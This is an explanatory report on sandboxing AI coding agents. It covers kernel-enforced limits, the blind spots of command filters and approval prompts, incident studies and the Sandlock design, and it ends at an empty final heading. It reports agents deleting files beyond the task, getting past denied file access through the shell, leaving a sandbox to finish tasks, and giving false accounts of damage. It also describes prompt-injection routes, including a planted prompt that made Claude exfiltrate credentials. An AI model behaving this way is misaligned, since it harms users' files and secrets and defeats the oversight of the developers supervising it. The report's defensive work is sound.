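# Sandboxed execution for AI agents: containing what they run and showing reviewers the result

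## What an agent sandbox does and what a reviewer is asked to approve

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running a program that the computer's owner does not fully trust. It limits which files the program can read or change and which other computers it can contact. Web browsers and phones used sandboxes long before AI agents did. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a file editor or a web search. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are the most common kind. A developer types a request in plain English, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has finished, often on the developer's own computer.

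The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) distinguishes generative AI, which produces text or images for a person to use, from agentic AI, which acts on other software without waiting for a person. An agent's bad command may therefore have run before anybody reads it. So the person in charge needs a way to limit what the agent can touch and to check what it did before accepting the work.

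This report uses one invented example throughout. A developer at a small software company asks an agent to package a new release, upload it to a hosting service and email customers the download link. The developer does not know that the company's packaging script has a bug that also deletes some of the source files.

### From a tool call to a running program

The model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot run the packaging script itself. When people say a model "uses a tool", they mean that it proposes a tool call, as *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains of the models made by OpenAI, its authors' employer. The harness is the application around the model that receives its tool calls and carries them out.

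Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request along with a description of each available tool. One of these is a shell tool, for which the model has to supply a command and can add a working directory and a time limit. For the release, the model's reply might be a short structured message that names the shell tool and gives the command `./package.sh`. The harness reads the message, perhaps asks the developer for permission, and runs the command. It then adds the command's output to the conversation and queries the model again. This goes on until the model replies with an ordinary message instead of a tool call, and a single request can lead to hundreds of calls along the way. (Usage is loose in this field. Bolin sometimes calls the harness itself "the agent".)

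Harnesses usually have built-in tools for common jobs such as reading or editing a file, and the harness's own code does that work. The shell tool instead starts a shell, which is a program that reads a line of text and starts whatever programs the line names. The harness starts the shell, the shell starts the packaging script, and the script may start a compiler and a compression program. Each of these is a child process, meaning a program that another program started and that then runs on its own. Their code is not part of the harness, and the harness does not carry out their steps, so a check on the tool call can miss much of what they do.

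All these programs depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to reach files, the network and devices. To open a file, delete one or connect to another computer, a program makes a request to the kernel, known as a system call. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel" and lists several hundred, including `open`, `unlink` (which removes a file's name) and `connect`. A deletion can begin as a shell command, a line of Python or a step in a build script, but it still reaches the kernel as a system call.

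The script normally runs with the developer's permissions. Every process on Linux carries numbers that identify a user and one or more groups, and the kernel checks these numbers to decide whether to allow an access. According to Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, a child process inherits copies of its parent's numbers and keeps them when it loads new code, except for some specially marked programs. If the developer started the harness, every process below it can therefore read the developer's private keys and delete the developer's personal files. The kernel cannot use these numbers to distinguish a command the model chose from one the developer chose.

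The chain does not have to run on the developer's machine. In the hosted arrangement that Xu and colleagues describe, OpenAI's service passes the model's commands to a container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's infrastructure. The commands then cannot reach the developer's photographs or anything else on the laptop, including things the task might need. OpenAI's *Local shell* documentation advises developers who run the commands on their own machines to sandbox the execution, or at least to check each command against strict allow and deny lists.

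### Where the harm comes from

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) has the best collection of cases so far, with 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 harnesses. (Running an agent in "YOLO mode" means letting it act without asking.) In 207 of the reports, somebody had suffered harm or had demonstrated a working attack. Of these, 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on, and where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered what was lost, 40% of the losses were permanent in whole or in part. People publish complaints when something has gone badly wrong, so the figures are poor evidence of how often agents cause damage, but better evidence of the kinds of damage they cause.

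Zhong and colleagues count the model as a cause in 168 reports. In the largest group of these, 130 reports, the model mistakenly took an action that did not match what the user wanted. One agent deleted files when the user had asked it to rename them. Another tried to remove a file named with a single tilde and deleted the user's home directory, because the shell reads an unescaped tilde as that directory. Telling the model to be careful has limited effect. In 56 reports the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of these, the harness had dropped the instruction when it shortened a long session to save space, so a better model would not have helped.

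More capable models may not avoid this kind of trouble either. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that they make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, sometimes around restrictions that nobody had written down. Anthropic has seen its Claude models leave a sandbox to complete a task. It also counts the user as a source of risk, for instance when someone orders a destructive command without understanding it.

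Attackers can also use prompt injection, in which they plant instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them as though they were part of its task. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists some places where they can do this, such as a code repository, a proposed change to one, the project's history, or the files in which developers leave standing instructions for agents. A database can keep a query separate from the values a stranger supplies, so that it never treats the values as commands. A language model has no such separation and predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. For this reason, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate the attack (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*). Agents inherit the weakness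 from the model at their core, as the Australian guidance points out. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released that guidance jointly with five other agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US.

Training does reduce the risk. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, and 5 or 6% of the time when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. But in an internal exercise that Anthropic describes from February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The two results are compatible because the request in the exercise came from the user, whose wishes the model is supposed to carry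 out, so it had little reason for suspicion.

Only 21 of the 290 reports involve prompt injection. Victims of successful credential theft have nothing to report until much later, so the low count is weak evidence that the attack is minor. In 8% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could establish what the user knew, the user never noticed the harm. These cases typically involved silent leaks that security researchers uncovered.

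Hostile third-party code can also do harm without misleading the model. Modern software depends on outside packages, and some of them run scripts during installation or building. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs `cargo build`, the standard build command for the Rust language, on a project that contains a malicious package. The package's script reads the user's private key and changes the user's shell settings. The model chose a sensible command and may never have read the script. The package's documentation can also contain a prompt injection, and Anthropic warns that the usual precautions for outside code, such as pinning versions and verifying signatures, do not protect against that injection.

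### Limiting damage and holding the result for review

People use the word "sandbox" for two separate jobs. One is to limit damage. If the credentials are not in the sandbox, nobody can steal them from it, whether the cause is a confused model, an injected instruction or a hostile package. This limit works even if nobody foresaw the particular failure. Anthropic calls this containment, and contrasts it with supervising the agent's behaviour step by step.

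The sandbox's other job is to let a person see what a run did before its changes take effect. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) mention both jobs in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of how developers build agents. They say that a sandbox limits what an agent can read and change, and also makes it possible to inspect the workspace and roll back changes. A person can review changes before they take effect only if the changes have not yet reached the real system. Keeping them separate until someone accepts them is called staging, and applying them to the real system is called committing. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that works this way. The agent sees its own changes as if they were in place, but only the user can commit or discard them.

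A system can contain an agent without staging its changes for review, or the reverse. A sandbox that confines an agent to the project folder but lets it write there directly limits the damage to the project, but the agent can still wipe that project. Staging can preserve every original file while a script sends the user's private key to a stranger, and discarding the staged changes does not undo the leak. Sensitive reads and network connections therefore need to be limited in advance, while ordinary file changes can wait for a reviewer.

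### Four things a reviewer can see

What the reviewer learns depends on what the harness puts on the screen. There are four main possibilities:

- The command reveals which program will start and with what arguments, but not what the program will do once it runs.
- The agent's description of its plan reveals what the model says it intends to do.
- A simulated result comes from a tool that works out its effects without carrying them out, and it reveals what should happen if the simulation matches the real run.
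- The actual staged result reveals what the run changed in the staged files, including changes that nobody intended.

Reviewers mostly see commands, which are weak evidence of what will run. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever `setup.py` contains. Zhong and colleagues found uninformative requests of this kind in 31 of their reports. Anthropic's usage records show that users approved roughly 93% of permission requests, which the company takes as a sign of fading attention. The approval rate alone does not prove this, because most requests are presumably harmless and deserve approval. But a reviewer who sees only the command has little basis for identifying the harmful ones.

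The agent's own description is easier to read, but it comes from the party under review. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could establish how the agent reacted to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account in another 11%. One agent reported no problems just after erasing a file. These accounts concern past actions, so they are only indirect evidence about plans. But plans have their own weakness, because the model writes them before the run, when it may not have read the script it proposes to start.

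A simulation can do better if the tool offers one and its author remembered every side effect. The staged result doesn't depend on anyone predicting the side effects, because the program has actually run. However, somebody has to let it run first, inside limits they trust, and the result covers only what the staging area holds.

For the invented release, that means the packaging. The script runs, writes the package and deletes the source files inside the sandbox. The upload and the emails also start there, as programs that open network connections, but they take effect on the hosting service's computers and in the customers' inboxes, where discarding the staged files cannot undo them.

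## Why checks inside the application lose sight of child processes

The harness's best chance to stop `./package.sh` is before the script starts, when it can compare the text of the command with a list of rules, show it to the developer or refuse to run it. A check made on a tool call before it runs is an application-level control. Once the script is running, the harness gets information about it mainly from what the script prints.

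### One approved command, step by step

In the invented release, the sequence goes like this:

1. The harness compares the characters `./package.sh` with its rules. If no rule settles the matter, it asks the developer, who sees the same characters and approves them.
2. The harness asks the kernel to create a new process and load a shell into it. It connects the shell's output to itself, so that it can collect whatever the shell and its child processes print.
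3. The shell starts the script's programs, such as the compiler. None of them has to ask the harness before starting others, because new processes come from the kernel.
4. The programs read, write and delete files through system calls, which go to the kernel and back without passing through the harness. This is when the bug deletes some of the source files.
5. The script ends. The harness receives the printed text and an exit code, a number that is zero if the script reports success, and hands both to the model.

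Deleting a file normally prints nothing. Unless the script's author made it print a message about its deletions, the only output the model receives is that the package is ready. This may partly explain why agents so often carry on after causing damage as if nothing had gone wrong.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much the harness misses. The paper's system, Caper, runs an agent's commands in a container and records the system calls. One command, which started a script for checking a project's dependencies, printed 165 bytes of text, while the record of its system calls came to 165 kilobytes. Most of such a record is routine, such as loading shared libraries, but this one also included the script reading a file of credentials and trying to connect to outside addresses.

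After the handover, a harness can still stop a command that runs for too long, and it can have the kernel record what its child processes do, as Caper does. That record comes from the kernel, not from the check on the command text. NVIDIA therefore slightly overstates the problem when it writes that the application has "no visibility into or control over the subprocess".

### When the safe and the harmful command are the same

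Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with `make`, a common tool that builds software by following instructions in a file called the Makefile. A user asks an agent to remove the old build files and recompile the project. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, as most programmers would. In one project, the Makefile's "clean" instructions delete only the `build/` folder, but in another they delete the source code and the project's recorded history. The request and the command are the same in both, so a reviewer who sees only these cannot tell the two projects apart.

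A short argument in Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, a paper about holding back an agent's actions until the whole task has passed a check, covers this case and many others. Take everything that happens in an agent's run, from the user's request to the last changed file, and call it the history, H. A safety mechanism M has access to only part of H. Chen and colleagues call this part a projection and write it as π_M(H). For a command filter, the projection is little more than the command string. Now suppose that H is a harmful history, H′ is a harmless one, and M's view of them is the same:

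π_M(H) = π_M(H′)

M decides from its view alone, so it has to treat the two histories alike. Allowing both lets the harm through, and blocking both stops legitimate work. Randomizing the decision does not help. If M blocks with probability p, it misses the harmful history with probability 1 − p and wrongly blocks the harmless one with probability p. The two error rates always add up to 1, so a stricter setting reduces missed harm only by increasing wrongful blocks by the same amount.

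A command allowlist that allows `make clean && make` does so whatever the Makefile contains, even after a colleague or the agent itself has edited it. A harness could tie the approval to the Makefile's exact contents, but a Makefile can start scripts, and those scripts can start other programs. The approval would have to cover each of those files too.

Filters have another weakness, which the projection argument doesn't cover. Many different commands can have the same effect, so anyone who wants to forbid deletion has to think of every program that can delete a file. Because the text of these commands differs, a long enough list of rules could in principle catch them all. When Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses in spring 2026, Claude Code came with about 150 default rules for shell commands, GitHub's Copilot with 122 and Codex with 120, which took up 4,700 lines of code. Cursor had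 none. Longer lists don't help, however, when a program starts without passing through the filter. Anthropic warns in its documentation that one type of rule in Claude Code matches the text of a call and misses a program that a script or a Makefile starts.

Checks that examine one tool call at a time can fail in the same way even without a child process. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it and posts the summary to a team chat. Each step is reasonable for the task. A check on the last step has to take into account that the summary came from a log containing a key. Searching the message for the key may not be enough, because the agent could have reworded or encoded it.

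### A test with identical commands

Wu and colleagues tested text-based checks on 102 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair have the same user request and the same command, and differ only in the code of the tool that the command starts. In the dangerous task, the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. In the "safe twin", the tool does only its job, so blocking that task is always a mistake.

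TS-Guard, a model trained to score the risk of proposed tool calls, blocked 8.8% of the dangerous commands and 8.8% of their safe twins. It missed the other 91.2% of the dangerous commands, so its two error rates add up to 100%, as expected from the projection argument. Qwen3Guard, another safety model, blocked nothing, so its error rates also add up to 100%. Wu and colleagues gave a language model a record of what each command had done and used it as an approver. It blocked 84.3% of the dangerous commands and only one of the 102 safe twins. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with their approver, keeping the agent and the approver model the same, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

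The text-based approvers may have had too little text. Wu and colleagues let their approver read the whole conversation between user and agent instead of only the command. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 44.1% to 17.6%, but the share of safe twins it blocked rose from 52.0% to 61.8%. The extra text could have helped because an agent sometimes reads a script before running it. The conversation then contains the script, so the dangerous task and its safe twin no longer look the same.

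A harness could go further and always read the script first. In another version of the test, the model predicted each command's effects from the command and the files it refers to. Harm then fell to 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 7.8% with observed effects. That is four tasks against eight out of 102, each run once, so the difference may be chance. But the approver still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, because a prediction left it unsure. These twins all run unfamiliar tools, and a developer would probably see fewer false alarms in ordinary work. Even so, few people would keep a check that blocked more than half of such harmless commands.

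The researchers built the test pairs themselves, and none of the tools checked for a sandbox or delayed its damage. The test is good evidence that the missing information matters, but weaker evidence of how well an approver with that information would do against a determined attacker.

### What 290 public reports add

Outside benchmarks, the main evidence is the study by Zhong and colleagues. Of their 290 reports, 205 come from GitHub issue trackers, where users report software faults. Another 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 of the reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated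 damage.

To find the causes, the researchers first worked through 100 reports by hand and defined a set of labels. An agent then labelled all 290 reports. The researchers used its labels for the first 100 to check their own, reviewed its output, and refined the definitions as they went.

The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and attacks, and each excludes reports where the answer was unknown. The agent overwrote or otherwise altered files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. Outside the project, the harm affected system files (15%), the user's own files (14%) and secrets (13%). Most users (83%) noticed the damage at once, and another 10% discovered it later. The agent recognised the harm and apologised in 21% of cases. Recovery was easy in 31% and took considerable effort in 29%, while 23% ended in total loss and 17% in partial loss.

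The causes cover all 290 reports. One report can have several, so the numbers add up to more than the totals.

| Role | Cause | Reports | Of which |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Model (168) | Wrong action | 130 | Wrong goal 76, wrong scope 50, misuse of a tool 27 |
| | Failure to follow an instruction | 56 | Ignored 38, lost when the harness shortened the session 28 |
| | Prompt injection | 21 | |
| Harness (218) | Guardrail failure | 147 | Way round through the shell 77, filter blind to effects 52, unsuitable sandbox 41 |
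| | Rigid policy | 130 | |
| User (105) | Automatic approval | 80 | |
| | Uninformative request | 31 | |

The 77 shell bypasses happen because the harness's rules for its built-in tools don't apply to the programs that a shell command starts. In several reports, the harness denied an agent access to a file through one tool, but the agent got it through the shell. In its guidance on Claude Code, the University of Vermont describes the built-in tools and the shell as two paths to the same files and warns that a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other.

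Removing some of the agent's tools doesn't close this gap as long as the shell remains. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), a paper on containing systems whose connections change, includes an inventory of every tool in one coding agent's session. It sorts the tools' effects into ten classes, such as writing a file or reaching a person. The shell alone could produce five of the ten, so removing every other tool would not have prevented those effects. The inventory covers a single session and was compiled by the agent, so the exact count means little for other products.

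In the 52 cases of a filter blind to effects, the harness checked the shell command, but the command's text was a poor guide to what happened when it ran. Only 41 of the 147 guardrail failures involve an unsuitable sandbox. If every failure falls under at least one of the three headings in the table, then at least 106 involve the shell or a filter, which is more than a third of all the reports.

People chose what to report, so the number of reports doesn't measure how often each product fails. Claude Code had 97 reports, Codex 61, Cursor 37, Gemini 32 and Copilot 28, and eight other harnesses accounted for the remaining 35. The differences may reflect the number of users and the habits of their communities as much as the safety of the products. The study also leaves out commands that the same filters stopped without anybody complaining.

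The reports are also evidence against just adding more rules and approval requests. Zhong and colleagues attribute 130 reports to rigid policies, because a fixed rule tends to be too loose for some tasks and too strict for others. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. Wiesen, an engineer on OpenAI's Codex team, describes a similar choice for Windows users before Codex had a sandbox there. They could approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or let the agent run everything without restriction.

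Saving a user's answers doesn't solve the problem either, because the harness stores them as text to match against later commands. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, Codex asked to run a command that would replace one word in a file. The command also included error handling and a follow-up search, and the "don't ask again" rule offered to the user would have allowed any later edit with the same editing program. A rule for the exact command would have been safer, but it would probably never have matched again.

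### Parts of the harness that run outside the sandbox

A kernel-enforced limit applies to a process and to every process it starts, so it restricts file writes by the shell, the packaging script and the compiler alike. For example, `git`, package managers and test runners all inherit the sandbox's limits when Codex starts them, according to OpenAI's documentation. But something has to apply the limit first, and NVIDIA notes that many harnesses do so only for shell commands.

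Claude Code's built-in sandbox is one of these. It is off by default, and when a developer turns it on it covers shell commands and the processes they start. Anthropic lists several things that stay outside:

- Hooks are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments, for example each time the user submits a prompt. They run with the developer's full access.
- Local tool servers are programs on the developer's machine that give the agent extra tools. Most use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. The harness starts these programs, and they too have the developer's full access.
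- The built-in file and web tools run within the harness's own process. Only its permission rules restrict them.

The built-in tools are the smallest worry on this list. They don't start arbitrary programs, so a file's path provides nearly all the information needed to check access. The danger is that a developer forgets to restrict a file in both the sandbox settings and the permission rules. If the sandbox settings stop shell commands from reading a file of passwords, the built-in reading tool can still open it until a permission rule forbids that too.

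Hooks and local servers, by contrast, are child processes themselves. As with the packaging script, the harness loses track of what they do, but here no kernel limit restricts them. NVIDIA points out that a project's repository can contain settings for hooks, so a tampered setting can affect everyone who copies the project. A command in the sandbox could also try to edit these settings so that the harness later runs something outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks writes to the files that define hooks and servers, even in folders the agent can otherwise change.

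Commands can also run outside the sandbox. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs shell commands without the sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can ask to run it again outside. In the ordinary mode the developer must approve this, but an existing rule that allows the command also approves the second attempt. A developer who allowed a command by its text may therefore have unknowingly agreed to run it without any kernel limit. Each default has a setting that turns it off.

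These exits exist because sandboxes block legitimate work. The 41 reports of unsuitable sandboxes include failed test suites and builds. When Zhong and colleagues compared Codex and Cursor, both offered to run failed commands outside the sandbox. Repeated offers like this led some users to turn the sandbox off.

A developer can avoid most of these gaps by putting the whole harness inside a boundary, not just its shell. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists several ways to do this, including a container, a virtual machine and a separate program that applies the same kernel limits to the entire Claude Code process. The boundary then also covers hooks, local servers and file tools. Anthropic considers the shell sandbox alone insufficient for unattended runs.

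### What application checks are still good for

The projection argument also applies to the kernel. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove an old part of a program, and in another session a faulty script removes the same files by accident. The system calls can be identical, so they don't show which deletion the user wanted. *AgentSight* (2025), a paper on monitoring AI agents, finds that some existing monitoring tools follow what happens in the application but miss what other processes do. Others record system calls but cannot distinguish a harmless task from a malicious one, because they have no information about the agent's goal.

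Kernel limits are still useful because the kernel has the facts needed to enforce them. At every attempt to write outside the project folder, it can decide whether to allow the write from which process is writing and where. But such a rule is crude, and would let the faulty script delete anything inside the project. To judge whether a deletion belongs to the task, a check needs the user's request, which is in the harness.

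The text of a command is also enough to catch some mistakes, because it often makes it obvious that the agent is going too far. Wu and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews actions in place of the user. It missed 17% of real actions that went beyond the user's request. Text-based checks did less well when Wu and colleagues used 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of development tasks in which a careless solution does harm. With no approval, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with between 14.8% and 18.8% with five text-based systems. The share of tasks that the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to between 44.0% and 53.1%. On this evidence, text-based checks prevent some harm but also prevent a fair amount of good work.

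Checks inside the application work better with tools whose calls state the whole effect. A call to a file-editing tool contains the change itself, so the harness can show it to the developer before applying it. Wu and colleagues leave such calls to the harness for this reason. If the edit puts harmful code into a script, the damage comes later, when something runs the script. Some tools also come with labels that describe their effects. According to OpenAI, Codex always asks for approval if a label marks a tool as destructive, even when another marks it as read-only. This works only if the tool's author has labelled it correctly.

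Records from the harness are also useful after the event. At OpenAI, an AI system uses Codex's logs to review security alerts, helping the security team separate expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from cases that need action. A kernel record of the same events would show a blocked connection but not the request that led to it. NVIDIA also sees command filters as a useful second line of defence in case somebody has misconfigured the sandbox.

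An application check can become much stronger when a kernel limit blocks other ways of doing the same thing. In the release, the company could give the agent a dedicated tool for sending email. Each call would contain the recipients and the message, so the harness could compare them with the customer list before sending anything. This check is of little use if the packaging script can contact a mail server itself. But if the kernel denies network access to everything the shell starts, and no hook or local server offers another way out, the agent can send email only through the checked tool.

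## Setting kernel-enforced limits on the agent's processes

To cover everything the shell starts, a limit must be in place before the shell runs its first instruction. Linux makes this possible because starting a program usually takes two steps. The harness calls the kernel to copy its own process, and the copy then calls the kernel to replace its code with the shell's. Between the two steps, the copy is still running the harness's code, which the developer trusts, so it can give the kernel a list of restrictions on itself before loading the shell.

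The shell and every process it starts keep the restrictions. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the Linux kernel's guide to one such mechanism, explains that a restricted process can add restrictions but can't remove them. The kernel then grants an access only if every set of restrictions allows it.

A few programs are marked so that the kernel runs them with another user's rights, often the administrator's, no matter who starts them. A sandboxed process could gain rights by running one. The kernel therefore accepts Landlock restrictions from an ordinary process only after the process gives up this ability for itself and its children.

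The restrictions don't apply to files that were already open. If the harness had a file of passwords open when it made the copy, and didn't close it, the shell may still be able to read it.

### What each mechanism can and cannot express

A Linux namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something that processes normally share, such as the arrangement of folders, the network or the list of running processes. Bubblewrap is a small tool that sets up namespaces without administrator rights and starts a program inside them. A guide to Codex on Mintlify describes a typical arrangement, in which the whole filesystem is read-only except for a few folders that Bubblewrap reattaches as writable. Inside those, it reattaches some protected folders as read-only, such as the one that holds the project's history.

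Bubblewrap is therefore good at exceptions within exceptions. It is much cruder with the network. A command in Claude Code's Linux sandbox gets a network namespace with no connection to the outside, which cuts off every host alike. To let some hosts through, Anthropic runs a proxy outside the sandbox and passes the permitted traffic through it. (Which hosts to permit is a separate question, for a later section.)

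Bubblewrap also can only restrict a path that exists, so to stop a command from creating a missing settings file, Claude Code puts an empty read-only file in its place while the command runs. If somebody kills the session before the empty file is removed, it stays there and Claude Code can't save its settings to that path later.

Salaün points out that any process can create a user namespace and hold every administrator privilege inside it, which exposes more of the kernel to attack. By default, Ubuntu 24.04 and later stop Bubblewrap from doing this, so developers have to add an exception to use Claude Code's sandbox there.

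Landlock leaves the normal view of the files in place and restricts what a process can do with them. The process lists the kinds of action to restrict, such as writing or deleting, and the kernel denies them except where a rule allows them. In the invented release, the rules could let the packaging script read the source folder but write and delete only in the output folder. The faulty deletion would still reach the kernel as a system call, but the kernel would return an error and leave the source files intact.

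A Landlock rule on a folder covers everything inside it, and access is allowed if any rule in a set grants it. A developer therefore can't allow the home folder while excluding the private keys inside it, and has to list the permitted folders within it individually. Network rules apply to TCP or UDP ports, the numbers that distinguish services on one computer, and can't specify a host, so a rule that opens port 443 for the upload also opens it for nearly every website. Landlock can't restrict some file operations, including changing a file's permissions or owner and looking up its size and dates, although the kernel's ordinary permission checks still apply to them.

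Seccomp filters system calls. A process gives the kernel a small filter, which the kernel runs at each call to decide whether to allow it. The filter can read which call is being made and the raw numbers passed with it. When a program opens a file, however, one of those numbers is only the memory address of the file's name, and the filter can't read what is stored there. Seccomp can therefore forbid a whole kind of call but not the opening of one particular file. Claude Code has an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to talk to each other. Without it, a sandboxed command might get a background service with more access to act on its behalf.

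On a Mac, Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt, which is part of macOS. The harness writes a profile with rules for files and the network, and macOS applies it to the command and its child processes. Claude Code's profile blocks Apple Events, the messages one Mac program uses to control another, and by default allows network connections only to the proxy. Seatbelt restricts access to the real machine but doesn't provide a separate one. On Linux, a sandboxed test can start a server and connect to it on a private version of `localhost`, the name a computer uses for itself. On macOS, the Claude Code setting that permits such connections also lets the command connect to every other service on the developer's `localhost`.

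On Windows, Codex uses restricted tokens, which start a process with reduced rights, along with file permissions and firewall rules (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model*). Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, so sandboxing it requires a Linux environment inside Windows.

### Decisions that have to wait until the program runs

All these rules are fixed in advance, but an agent's needs change during a task. For example, installing a project's packages requires the network, but running its tests afterwards often doesn't. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox for this situation. Wang's company publishes the sandbox as open source. It needs no administrator rights and can work without namespaces.

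Sandlock makes each decision at the earliest point where it can do so safely. Readable and writable folders, permitted ports and forbidden system calls are known before the program starts, so Sandlock turns them into Landlock and seccomp rules, which the kernel enforces. Other decisions depend on values that exist only at run time, such as the address a program tries to connect to or the arguments it passes when starting another program. For these, Sandlock uses seccomp to pause the system call and notify a supervisor, a part of Sandlock that runs outside the sandbox. The supervisor can allow the call, refuse it or carry out the action itself. If neither the kernel rules nor the supervisor can enforce a limit reliably, Sandlock refuses the operation.

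The new process applies its Landlock rules and its filter, then waits for the supervisor's signal before loading the program, so that the supervisor is ready before the untrusted code runs.

Suppose the release may contact only the hosting service. Sandlock looks up the service's address once at the start and stores it, so nobody can redirect the approved name to another machine during the run. The developer can't approve a pattern such as "any address at example.com", because Sandlock needs a definite address to check. When the script tries to connect, the supervisor compares the destination with the stored address. Rules can also permit only certain kinds of web request or certain pages, in which case the supervisor sends the connection through a local proxy that reads the request. The proxy can read encrypted requests only if the program trusts the sandbox's certificate.

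A harness can also register a function that Sandlock calls at selected moments, such as when one program starts another. This lets the harness adjust the kernel's limits using what it knows about the task. For example, the function could cut off the network for the rest of the run when the test runner starts. Wang and Zheng warn against treating a program's name as protection, since hostile code can rename a program or reimplement it, so they use the name only as a signal to tighten the other limits.

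A developer can also split a task into stages with different limits, where each stage's output becomes the next stage's input. One stage might read private data without any network access, while another uses the network but receives only what the first stage passes on. Sandlock doesn't stop the first stage from passing on a secret, so the developer is responsible for keeping the private data separate.

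Sandlock's limits on memory and the number of processes are weaker than its other limits. Linux normally enforces these limits with cgroups, which Sandlock avoids, so its supervisor keeps count. Wang and Zheng consider this enough for faulty programs but not for code that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine's resources. They also assume that the kernel has no exploitable flaw. They recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, for hostile code on a machine that several customers share.

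### The race between checking and using

A supervisor that inspects a system call can approve one value while the kernel acts on another. Suppose the packaging script tries to connect to a server. It stores the server's address in its memory and passes the kernel a pointer to it. The kernel pauses the call, and the supervisor reads the address, recognises the hosting service and lets the call continue. The kernel then reads the address from the same place in memory to make the connection. If another thread of the script has changed the address in between, the kernel connects to a server the supervisor didn't check.

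Programmers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race. Wang and Zheng credit the classic account, Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003), with cataloguing such races in security tools that intercept system calls.

Sandlock prevents the race for network connections by never letting the original call continue. The supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and uses it to connect, so later changes to the script's memory have no effect. It makes the connection on a duplicate of the script's socket (the kernel object that represents a connection). The supervisor also checks before and after each read that the paused process is still the one that made the call, in case that process has exited and another has taken its place.

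Landlock handles file names inside the kernel, so they never reach the harness's function. Its access check doesn't depend on reading the program's memory a second time.

Starting a program is more difficult, because the call replaces the code of the process that makes it, and the supervisor can't make that replacement from outside. The supervisor therefore lets the original call continue, but first it freezes every other thread and process that could change the same memory. While they are frozen, it reads the arguments and calls the harness's function. On systems whose security settings forbid the freezing, Sandlock refuses to start the program.

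Sandlock has to register new processes before they run any code so that it can freeze the right ones, and this slows process creation. In a test, creating 1,000 confined processes took about 530 milliseconds, or roughly 1,900 processes a second. Without the harness's function, Sandlock skips this registration, and the rate was about 30% higher.

### Sandlock's checks and measurements

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks to see whether the limits work. Four covered reads and writes inside and outside the permitted folders. Two tried a permitted and a forbidden host, and two tried a private folder from a stage that had access to it and one that didn't. The last two exceeded the limits on memory and the number of processes. Sandlock allowed or blocked the action correctly in all ten. But the checks are simple, and Wang and Zheng didn't try to win the race or attack the supervisor in any of them, so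 the race fix is supported only by the reasoning behind it.

The timings come from an ordinary workstation with 8 GB of memory. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a program that prints one line of text, which hardly matters even if an agent runs dozens of commands a minute. Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, handled about 75,000 writes and 74,000 reads a second with or without Sandlock. A slowdown was unlikely because the test used only the fixed rules, which left the supervisor almost nothing to do while Redis answered requests.

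Messages that go through the supervisor are slower. When both the sender and the receiver were in a sandbox, the median round-trip time for a small message rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, and the slowest 1% took at least 114 microseconds, up from at least 33. A call to a language model takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so an extra 35 microseconds is negligible. The delay could add up in a test suite that exchanges millions of small messages with a database.

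Python, the Node runtime for JavaScript, `make` and the test tool pytest all ran without modification once they had access to their temporary folders. Wang and Zheng don't time a large build, which would be a useful test for an agent sandbox because builds open many files and start many processes. The slowdown would depend partly on whether the supervisor had to hold back file changes for review, which a later section covers.

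### Which coding agents come with a sandbox switched on

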